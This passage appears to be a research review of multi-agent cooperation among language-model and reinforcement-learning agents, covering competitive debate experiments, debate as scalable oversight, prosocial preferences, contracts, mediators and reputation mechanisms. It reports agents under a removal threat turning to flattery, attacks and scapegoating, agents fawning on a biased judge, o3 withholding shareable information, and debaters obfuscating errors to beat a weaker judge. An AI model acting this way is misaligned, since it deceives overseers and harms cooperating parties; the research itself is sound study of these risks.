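Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, put four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) into a group discussion. In each round, all four read the earlier proposals and wrote new ones. In the competitive version, the prompt called the discussion a zero-sum game with one winner and said that the loser would be removed from the platform. It also said that the agents' first priority was the task.

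A language model rated every proposal for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated self-praise and attacks on others. The average of these ratings is the over-competition score. Factuality measures how well evidence from a web search supported the claims in a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried adding a fair judge, a separate model that scored the proposals and criticised them after each round:

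| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | With threat | With threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

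The threat harmed performance most on the two tasks without a single right answer. Essays drifted off topic in 81% of cases, up from 15% in ordinary debate, though research proposals drifted slightly less often. Accuracy on search questions fell only slightly, and ten agents under the same threat scored 0.23, almost the same as four agents in ordinary debate.

The fair judge reduced the hostile behaviour and restored some of the lost factuality, but it also halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard questions need. Another possible reason is that the judge's prompt did not include the correct answers. It had to score how accurate an answer was likely to be and how much confidence it showed, so it could favour a clear, confident mistake over a hesitant correct answer. The researchers did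 not add the judge to an ordinary debate, so its effect may also depend on the threat.

A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it wrote, made the agents more sycophantic and less aggressive. They apparently adjusted their behaviour to please the judge, even when the quality of their proposals made no difference.

### Wording or incentive

In the basic version of this experiment, the threat existed only in the prompt. No agent lost anything, and no training rewarded the winners. The prompt also introduced several things at once, including a single winner, an evaluator and removal from the platform. The results therefore show only how these models respond to a description of a brutal contest, not what they would do if a neutral prompt described the same payoffs. The models may partly have been playing the expected role.

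In one variation, agents could actually be removed. Each round they voted on the worst proposal, and the agent that wrote it left the debate. Compared with the basic version, self-praise in the essays fell from 1.80 to 1.03 and attacks on others from 1.17 to 0.69. Real removal should have increased the hostility if the incentive alone had caused it, but the vote also changed who was judging, and agents may have toned down their essays to avoid offending voters. Voting became more strategic as the group shrank. In the essay debates, the rating for scapegoating (criticizing a rival to protect oneself) rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

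El and Zou's experiment did the opposite, asking for honesty in the prompt but rewarding popularity in training. Fault rates usually rose despite the instruction, though most messages still passed the checks. Neither study varied the prompt wording and the reward separately. A designer could do so with four runs of one system, combining a neutral or threatening prompt with training that does or does not reward winning.

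### The case for debate before a judge

Some researchers want agents to compete for a judge's approval because rivalry can expose errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two agents defend different answers to a question, each tries to refute the other, and a judge who knows less than either decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so an agent gains by pointing out its opponent's false claims. The proposal relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

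In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In El and Zou's experiment, greater persuasiveness usually came with more faults, but their writers could not reply to each other and their audience had no genuine quotations.

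Later results are more mixed. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate does seem to help people on some disputed questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 with about 10% higher accuracy after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

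A debater can also win by hiding its errors, for example by breaking a false argument into so many steps that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a form of debate in which one agent divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The proof relies on stated assumptions and does not establish that trained models will behave this way.

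### Checking claims and protecting rivals

Competition for a judge's approval is more likely to reward honesty when the judge can check what the agents claim, even if it checks only some of their messages. Suppose a false claim raises an agent's chance of beating an honest rival from 50% to 56%, and the judge checks a share *q* of messages and rejects every false one it checks. A lying agent then wins with probability 0.56 × (1 − *q*), which is below 50% once *q* exceeds about 11%, so checking one message in nine would make honesty the better choice. If the false claim raised the chance to 80%, the judge would have to check more than 37.5%. Checking does not help if the judge cannot recognise a false claim, as was the case for El and Zou's simulated customers and perhaps for Ma and colleagues' fair judge.

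The effects of competition also depend on how agents can harm their rivals. In debate, an agent can attack its opponent's claims, and a successful attack gives the judge useful information. An agent that deletes a rival's files, withholds data or votes to remove a stronger competitor gains rank but destroys something the designer wanted. Separate workspaces and access permissions make such sabotage harder, and rewards based on measured output make it pointless. Where agents review each other's work, the designer can reward them for finding errors that an independent test confirms, and exclude their opinions when deciding which agents stay.

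## Giving agents a stake in one another's payoffs

Permissions and audits limit the harm that selfish agents can do to one another. A designer who trains or instructs the agents can also change their goals without changing the rules. Researchers call an agent prosocial if it gives weight to others' payoffs as well as its own.

### The prosocial weight

The usual formula adds a multiple of social welfare to the agent's own payoff:

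*Vᵢ* = *uᵢ* + *λ* × *W*

Here *uᵢ* is what agent *i* earns, *W* is the sum of all agents' payoffs, and *λ* is the prosocial weight. A selfish agent has a weight of 0. As the weight grows, the agent's objective approaches a team reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the sum by 1. It therefore changes *V* by *λ* − 1, so any weight above 1 makes cooperation dominant. With a weight of 2, the agents' objectives are:

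| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| **A defects** | 9, 6 | 5, 5 |

The environment still pays 2 to each of two cooperators. Only the numbers that the agents try to maximise have changed.

Because *W* includes an agent's own payoff, an agent that gives *W* a weight above 1 still values its own payoff more than the other agent's. With a weight of 1, its own payoff counts twice and the other agent's counts once, so its own makes up 2/3 of the total. A weight above 1 is therefore equivalent to keeping less than 2/3 of one's own reward, and 2/3 is the limit that reward exchange gave for this game. With *n* agents, a weight of *λ* corresponds to keeping a share of (1 + *λ*)/(1 + *nλ*).

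Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define a game's selfishness level as the smallest weight at which some Nash equilibrium without randomisation also maximises social welfare. For the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. For a public goods game with *n* agents and multiplier *c*, where *c* is between 1 and *n*, it is

(1 − *c*/*n*) / (*c* − 1)

With a multiplier of 1.6, this gives a weight of 1 for four agents and 1.4 for ten, and it never exceeds 1.67 however large the group. The weight rises slowly because a contributed token adds 0.6 to total welfare whatever the group's size. The share of its own reward that each agent can keep describes the same requirement, but it falls from 0.4 to 0.16 and then towards zero as the group grows.

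The definition requires only that at least one equilibrium be optimal. In the earlier stag hunt, where two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. Selfish agents can still get stuck in mutual defection, and cooperation becomes dominant only with a weight above 1. A designer who cannot control which equilibrium the agents reach should use the stricter test that cooperation be dominant.

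Apt and Schäfer also find that some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, have an infinite selfishness level. Suppose two agents draw on a shared resource, and each unit is worth 1 minus the total amount drawn. Welfare is highest when each draws 0.25. If one agent draws slightly more, its own gain is roughly proportional to the extra amount, while the group's loss is proportional to the square of that amount, so some small overuse benefits the agent at any finite weight. Prosocial weights still raise welfare in this example, from 89% of the best possible level with selfish agents to 98% with agents that have a weight of 1.

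### Inequity aversion

An agent can also care about how rewards are divided. In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for reinforcement learning:

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *α*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − *β*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

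The sums run over all other agents *j*. The *α* term lowers an agent's reward when others earn more than it does, and the *β* term lowers it when others earn less. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is now worth 3 − 3*β*, so an agent with *β* above 1/3 does better by cooperating with a cooperator. Defecting is still the better reply to a defector, because it is worth 1 and cooperating is worth −3*α*. Guilt therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by removing greed as a motive for defecting but leaving fear. Envy strengthens the fear motive, while a prosocial weight above 1 removes both motives.

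Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on early versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents could also fine each other, which took 1 from the fining agent's reward and 50 from the target's. Because agents collect rewards at different times, each compared its running total with the others', and older rewards counted for less in these totals.

Guilt worked best in the river-cleaning game. When all five agents in a group had it, two consistently cleaned, and the others had apples to eat. Envy did not help there, since fining an idle agent does not directly make cleaning more attractive. But in the harvesting game, a single envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined those that took too much. The fines wasted a large amount of reward. Guilt produced only a small improvement in that game.

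The timing of the extra reward also mattered. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but causes damage much later, so a learning agent may never learn that one causes the other. Guilt and envy change an agent's reward as soon as inequality appears. When the researchers delayed this signal, its benefit disappeared. Social preferences can therefore help agents learn, in addition to changing which action is best for them, but the designer has to choose a preference that suits the dilemma.

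### Mixed preferences and stag hunts

Psychologists call a person's preference for how to divide rewards with others their social value orientation. Someone with a competitive orientation maximises the difference between their own payoff and others', which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a zero-sum game. Other people maximise their own payoff, the group's total or only what others receive. In reinforcement learning, the designer sets a target division and adjusts an agent's reward based on it.

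*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) compared populations with mixed and identical orientations in two Markov games. The results suggest that agents from mixed populations learn policies that perform better and work in a wider range of situations. This is probably because each agent encounters more varied behaviour during training, much as varied opponents help in competitive games. But *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still describes the link between diverse preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

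A designer who controls only one agent may also gain by making it prosocial. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) found that one prosocial agent can make a group of learners more likely to reach the good outcome, which can raise that agent's long-run payoff. They found the same result in more complex environments where agents learned from raw pixels.

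The stag hunt above shows why. A selfish agent gains from cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time, so two learners that start out cautious tend to end up defecting. An agent with a prosocial weight of 0.5 gains from cooperating if its partner does so more than one time in eight. Once it cooperates reliably, a selfish partner earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the partner learns to cooperate too. The prosocial agent then earns 4 instead of 1. The same approach fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish partner's best reply to a reliable cooperator is to defect.

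Researchers have since trained language models in similar ways. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a small model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version of the reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and another penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. This fine-tuning could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. These games are much simpler than shared codebases or markets, so the result is only modest evidence about how an agent would behave there.

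### The argument that good rules are not enough

If a designer can write good contracts, prosocial agents might seem unnecessary. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that they are still needed because contracts cannot cover everything. In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but it cannot require real effort if nobody can observe effort. The argument has four premises:

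1. A mechanism can respond only to what its enforcer can verify. If two situations look the same to the enforcer, the mechanism has to treat them the same way.
2. Some situations that look the same call for different actions. Thorough testing may be worth its cost for a payment system and wasteful for a prototype, for instance, and the enforcer may be unable to tell which one the agents are building.
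3. Whichever available mechanism the designer chooses, there is some chance of a situation in which no welfare-maximising set of actions is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. Huang and colleagues call this condition strict incontractibility.
4. The agents themselves can tell which situation they are in and which actions would be best for the group.

Huang and colleagues conclude from the third premise that selfish agents fall short of the best possible welfare on average, even if they always reach their best equilibrium. They call this shortfall the cooperation gap. They conclude from the fourth premise that agents with a large enough prosocial weight can close the gap, because the best actions are then an equilibrium.

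The third premise, that no optimal outcome is an equilibrium, comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it implies that every equilibrium is worse than the optimum. The first two premises make the third plausible but do not establish it, so the argument depends mainly on whether it holds in practice.

Huang and colleagues give two main reasons to think it can. The first is missing evidence. If careless work leaves the same records as careful work, any fine or bonus applies equally to both and cannot change an agent's choice between them. The second is a limit on penalties. In the four-agent public goods game, an agent gains 6 by keeping its tokens, so if the largest possible fine is 5, the agent will free ride even when everyone can see it.

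The condition fails if contracts can cover everything that matters, or if payments for the right outcome can be as large as necessary, and Huang and colleagues accept this limit. It can also fail when nobody can observe effort but a designer can measure every agent's final payoff, because the designer can then pool the payoffs into a team reward. The economists Maskin and Tirole made a related argument in 1999 that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may not need a contract that describes every situation. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed those assumptions. That reply has less force when one designer measures the payoffs and sets the rewards, so their argument is strongest for agents with different owners, whose costs and benefits are private.

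The fourth premise also has limits. Sometimes the agents know no more than the enforcer, and they can care about the group without knowing what would help it. Even when they know, the best outcome may not be their only equilibrium, as with the two robots that have to lift a box together.

### The experiments with contracts

Huang and colleagues tested their argument with five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, each agent chose whether to cooperate and also whether to make a high or low effort. The agents could negotiate a contract, which software then enforced in some runs, but the contract could not depend on effort. The prompt told some agents to be selfish and others to be prosocial, and a third group received no such instruction. The table gives the percentage of games that reached the outcome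 with the highest welfare, averaged over the models:

| Game | Contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| | Unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| | Enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt | None | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| | Unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| | Enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Selfish agents under enforced contracts cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but often chose low effort. Huang and colleagues measured a cooperation gap of 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. In versions without the effort choice, where a contract could cover everything, the gap was only 16 points in each game and may have been due to chance. This supports the claim that hidden effort caused most of the failures.

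These gaps measure how many games missed the optimum, which exaggerates the welfare loss. Selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt's best selfish equilibrium, one agent makes a high effort and the other a low one. By the researchers' formula, this equilibrium loses only 1/24 as much welfare as mutual defection does.

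The middle column also weakens the case for making agents prosocial. Agents with no instruction to be selfish or prosocial reached the optimum in 82% to 94% of games once they had a contract, even an unenforced one. The prompt for unenforced contracts included an instruction to honour the commitment, which may explain part of this. Still, for these models, an agreement produced most of the gain without an instruction to be prosocial.

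Without a contract, the same models were much less cooperative. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's prosocial weight from its choices in the simpler games. GPT-4o's weight was at least about 4, though they could not determine it precisely from the data, and the other four models' weights were at or near zero. Tewolde and colleagues found a similar contrast between GPT-4o and newer models.

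The researchers also had groups of five agents fish from a shared lake in the GovSim simulation. Averaged over all types of contract, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for about four months longer in a twelve-month run. The most a group could catch with steady regrowth was 600 tons. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons with steady regrowth and had no clear effect when regrowth was random.

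Much of this advantage is unrelated to the theory. With steady regrowth, the agents could have written an ideal contract, but they drafted poor ones. They often set catch limits far too low, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient. Random regrowth tests the theory more closely because a contract could not anticipate each month's rate, but prosociality raised the catch there by 109 tons, no more than it did overall. Prosocial agents managed the lake better, but the fishing results are weak evidence that gaps in contracts were the reason.

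In the lake experiment, the prosocial prompt also told each agent that its reward would be the whole group's catch. The agents may have been responding to what looked like a team reward, so the experiment does not show that they would give weight to others' rewards if told that each agent's reward was separate. When Yadav and colleagues combined a group goal with individual payoffs, o3 withheld information it could have shared without lowering its own payoff. A designer cannot assume that a sentence in the prompt will set an agent's prosocial weight.

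### Exploitation and the choice of agent

A prosocial agent with a weight above 1 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma even when it knows the other agent will defect. It then earns 0 and the selfish agent earns 3, for a total of 3, compared with 2 if both had defected. The system's designer may still be satisfied with this result, but the prosocial agent's owner will not be. In larger groups, exploitation can also destroy total welfare. Huang and colleagues report that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because cooperation required nearly everyone to have the same preference.

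One response is to train agents to cooperate only with partners that do the same. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues attempted this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models more opportunistic in social dilemmas. They therefore used an algorithm that accounts for how the other agent learns, to try to train agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit. Conditional cooperation requires repeated dealings or reliable information about the partner, because an agent in a single anonymous encounter cannot tell whether its partner will cooperate.

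Owners also have a reason to deploy selfish agents. Suppose each owner in a prisoner's dilemma chooses between a selfish agent, which will defect, and a prosocial one, which will cooperate. The owners then face the same dilemma, and deploying a selfish agent is dominant. Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict dilemma everyone does better if all agents are prosocial than if all are selfish, but this gives no single owner a reason to be the first to deploy a prosocial agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that an owner can gain by doing so in a stag hunt, however.

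Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code and cooperate only with those that are verifiably prosocial. Software is easier to inspect than human motives, but a prompt does not reliably show how a model will behave, and an owner could change it after the inspection. Like a contract on effort, certification must depend on something that outsiders cannot easily verify. A designer who controls every agent avoids this problem.

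### When altruism makes congestion worse

A group of prosocial agents can do worse than a group of selfish ones. Suppose agents A and B can both use a road that takes 10 minutes if one of them uses it and 20 minutes if both do. A also has a private route that takes 25 minutes, and B has one that takes 15.

If both are selfish and A starts on its private route while B uses the road, A switches to the road to save 5 minutes. B then switches to its private route, which also saves it 5 minutes. Together, the two moves cut the total from 35 minutes to 25, the lowest possible. Agents that care only about the total stay where they started, because either move alone would raise it to 40 minutes.

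*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) reports a 2010 result by Caragiannis and colleagues for networks in which the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of users. If each agent puts weight *α* on the total delay and 1 − *α* on its own, the total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most (5 + 4*α*)/(2 + *α*) times the lowest possible. This limit rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones. A more general formula in the 2011 paper gives an upper limit of 7 when fully altruistic and selfish agents share a network, but it does not show that such a bad outcome occurs.

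Altruism has the opposite effect on the best equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer cite other researchers' proof that the delay at the best equilibrium in these networks is at most 2/(1 + *α*) times the lowest possible delay. This limit falls from 2 to 1 as agents become fully altruistic. A designer who can guide agents to a good equilibrium therefore has more reason to make them altruistic than one who must accept whichever equilibrium they reach.

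Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no route is always the cooperative choice. This is a fair defence of their theorem, but a designer then has to know which kind of game the agents are playing before changing their preferences. The shape of the network matters too. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, looked for conditions that guarantee that adding altruists to a selfish population reduces total congestion. They studied networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, with so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic. The example with two agents also has roads side by side, but each agent is half of the traffic, so results for large crowds do not apply to it.

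## Contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated dealings

To make an agent prosocial, a designer needs some control over how its owner trains or instructs it. The designer of a platform shared by agents with different owners usually lacks that control but can change the rules for how the agents interact. The aim is to make cooperation the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

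Tewolde and colleagues compare four ways of encouraging cooperation: repeated dealings with the same partner, records of past behaviour, a mediator that can act for the agents, and contracts with payments. All four leave the agents' original options open, and none adds outside rewards. A contract, for example, only transfers payoffs between agents.

### The four mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma

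Suppose agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they play again. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until either agent defects and then defects in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − *δ*) in total. An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

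2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another round is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.

Cooperation requires that the agents not know which round will be the last. Defection in a known last round can't be punished later, so both would defect in it. They would then defect in the round before, since nothing they did there could change the last round, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. Under grim trigger, one mistake also ends cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move and did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, lets a partner that has defected restore cooperation by cooperating again.

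If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. With reputation, later partners who see the defector's record can retaliate instead. If all of them see it and respond by defecting, the calculation is the same as for repeated play with one partner. If only a share *p* see it and the rest cooperate, a defector can expect 3 − 2*p* in each later round, and cooperation is at least as good as defection if *p* × *δ* ≥ 1/2. When *δ*, the chance of another round, is 0.8, at least 62.5% of later partners have to see the record.

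Reputation can also weaken the threat against defecting, because agents punish defectors by defecting themselves. Later partners who see only that an agent defected cannot tell whether it exploited a cooperator or punished a defector, so the agent may prefer to let defectors go unpunished. A norm called standing solves this problem by making an agent lose its good standing only when it defects against a partner in good standing. To apply the norm, agents need to know whom their partner played against, what those agents had done before, and so on back through earlier interactions.

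A mediator is a program that chooses an action for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates only if both agents delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

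Delegating is at least as good as either alternative in every column, so A can delegate without trusting B. If the mediator also cooperated for an agent that delegated alone, delegating would be another way of cooperating, and a selfish B would defect.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give the example of a contract under which any defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out:

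| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, as it would be with any payment above 1. Both agents also have a reason to sign, because each expects 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about games in which the players act once and simultaneously. If some combination of actions is better for every player than one of the game's Nash equilibria, adding any of the four mechanisms lets the players get the payoffs of that combination in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough.

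The proof extends the idea of grim trigger. The agents follow a plan that leads to the better combination, and if anyone departs from it, they all return to the old equilibrium. This threat is credible because no agent can gain by being the only one not to return. Under mediation, the mediator plays the better combination if everyone delegates and the old equilibrium otherwise. Under a contract, each agent that plays its part collects a large payment from every other agent, and the payments cancel out if every agent plays its part. Agents also have to choose the mediator or contract, so under the plan they propose the right one, vote only for it, and return to the old equilibrium if a different one wins.

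Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. An agent has no reason to build a good record if its partners will defect regardless. In the mediator's table, A earns 1 against a defector whether A delegates or defects. If A expects B to reject a contract, A loses nothing by rejecting it too, because signing alone would change nothing. The mechanisms make cooperation possible among selfish agents, but only if the agents expect each other to cooperate.

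The guarantee is also weaker for some forms of reputation. If agents see only their partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may rely on punishments that agents would not carry out.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

CoopEval tests whether language models find the cooperative equilibrium. Its six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. They played four games:

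- The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above.
- A public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets that same price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives the price down to 2.
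- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if the investor trusts and the trustee shares. But the trustee would get 20 by keeping everything, so a wary investor holds back and both get 4.

Every possible match-up of models played each game three times under each mechanism except reputation, where partners had to vary. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1. Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design was available in the game. A contract also needed every player's signature.

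The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated process of selection among the models:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
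| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation: earlier partners' records too | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts had the best average, but repetition did better in the trust game. Repetition did much worse in the public goods game, where an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one free rider also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which left little cooperation to sustain. Adding more games could easily change the order of the mechanisms, since there were only four and the differences between them were so large.

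Individual agents can also lose out when the average is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its results varied widely across the three repeats, so a few bad contracts may account for much of the loss.

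### Selection among the models

These averages treat all the models as equally common. In practice, owners may abandon models that earn little and copy those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. All models start with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies every model's share by exp(0.1 × its average payoff against the current population), then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

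Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators earn an average payoff of 1 and defectors 2, so after one step the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5%, and it eventually approaches zero. If a contract makes each lone defector transfer 1.5 to its cooperating partner, cooperators average 1.75 and defectors 1.25, so the cooperators' share rises toward 100%.

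A simulation of selection among the models over 1,000 steps showed the same pattern. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, between 90% and 100% of outcomes became cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for reputation because, with changing partners, they did not have the payoffs for each match-up that the calculation needs.

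Selection changed how common the models were, but not how they behaved. Against the final populations, GPT-4o would still have achieved only 25% of the possible gain under mediation and 37% under contracts. The near-perfect averages therefore show that models which handle a mechanism well can displace those that do not, but not how the survivors would do against a newcomer trained to exploit them.

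### Why similar guarantees gave different results

The theorem gives similar guarantees for all four mechanisms, but the models' average gain ranged from 23% to 80%. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this may be because some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, the final decision is only whether to delegate. Under reputation, each agent has to predict a partner's behavior from its history and work out how later partners will judge its own response.

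The models' behaviour under reputation fits this explanation. In their written reasoning, they expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies 58% of the time, far more than under any other mechanism. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. When models in the prisoner's dilemma saw only their partner's own record, their gain fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a longer expected future should make cooperation easier.

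Whether the longer records did harm is less clear. They gave worse results in all four games under the main settings, but better results in the prisoner's dilemma under two of the five settings the researchers tried.

Mediation and contracts may also have done better because the models could propose and vote before playing, which helped them settle on one plan. A single good proposal was often enough. Under reputation, the models had no comparable chance to agree on how to treat a partner with a bad record. Tewolde therefore warns against using the ranking to judge whole families of mechanisms, since a different form of reputation might do better.

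Some models also failed to use a good mechanism when they had one. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts before selection and about equally well afterwards. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action as dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Three runs per match-up are too few to judge any particular pair of models. The games are also far simpler than most real dealings, with few actions, payoffs that everyone knows, and software that carries out every contract perfectly. A high score is not always good for outsiders. In the traveller's dilemma, the sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, but the score leaves out the customers' losses because customers are not players in the game.

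### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues studied contracts among reinforcement-learning agents, including in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If none does, the contract transfers rewards between the agents based on their actions for the rest of the episode. In Clean Up, for example, the other agents together transfer some of their reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removes from the river.

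With payments, agents can reach outcomes that some of them would otherwise reject. In a traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 per step of delay, while each slower car in front of it loses only 1. The best plan for the group delays the cars, but their owners would refuse it unless the ambulance compensated them. The theorem of Tewolde and colleagues applies only to outcomes that every player already prefers, so it does not cover this plan.

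Christoffersen and colleagues also prove the stronger result that every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare if a single agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts. The proof uses a contract that makes any agent departing from the best plan pay the most it could earn in the whole game. The proposer also charges the others a signing fee equal to their gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could propose mutual cooperation and charge B a fee of just under 1. B would end up with slightly more than the 1 it gets without a contract, and A with almost 3.

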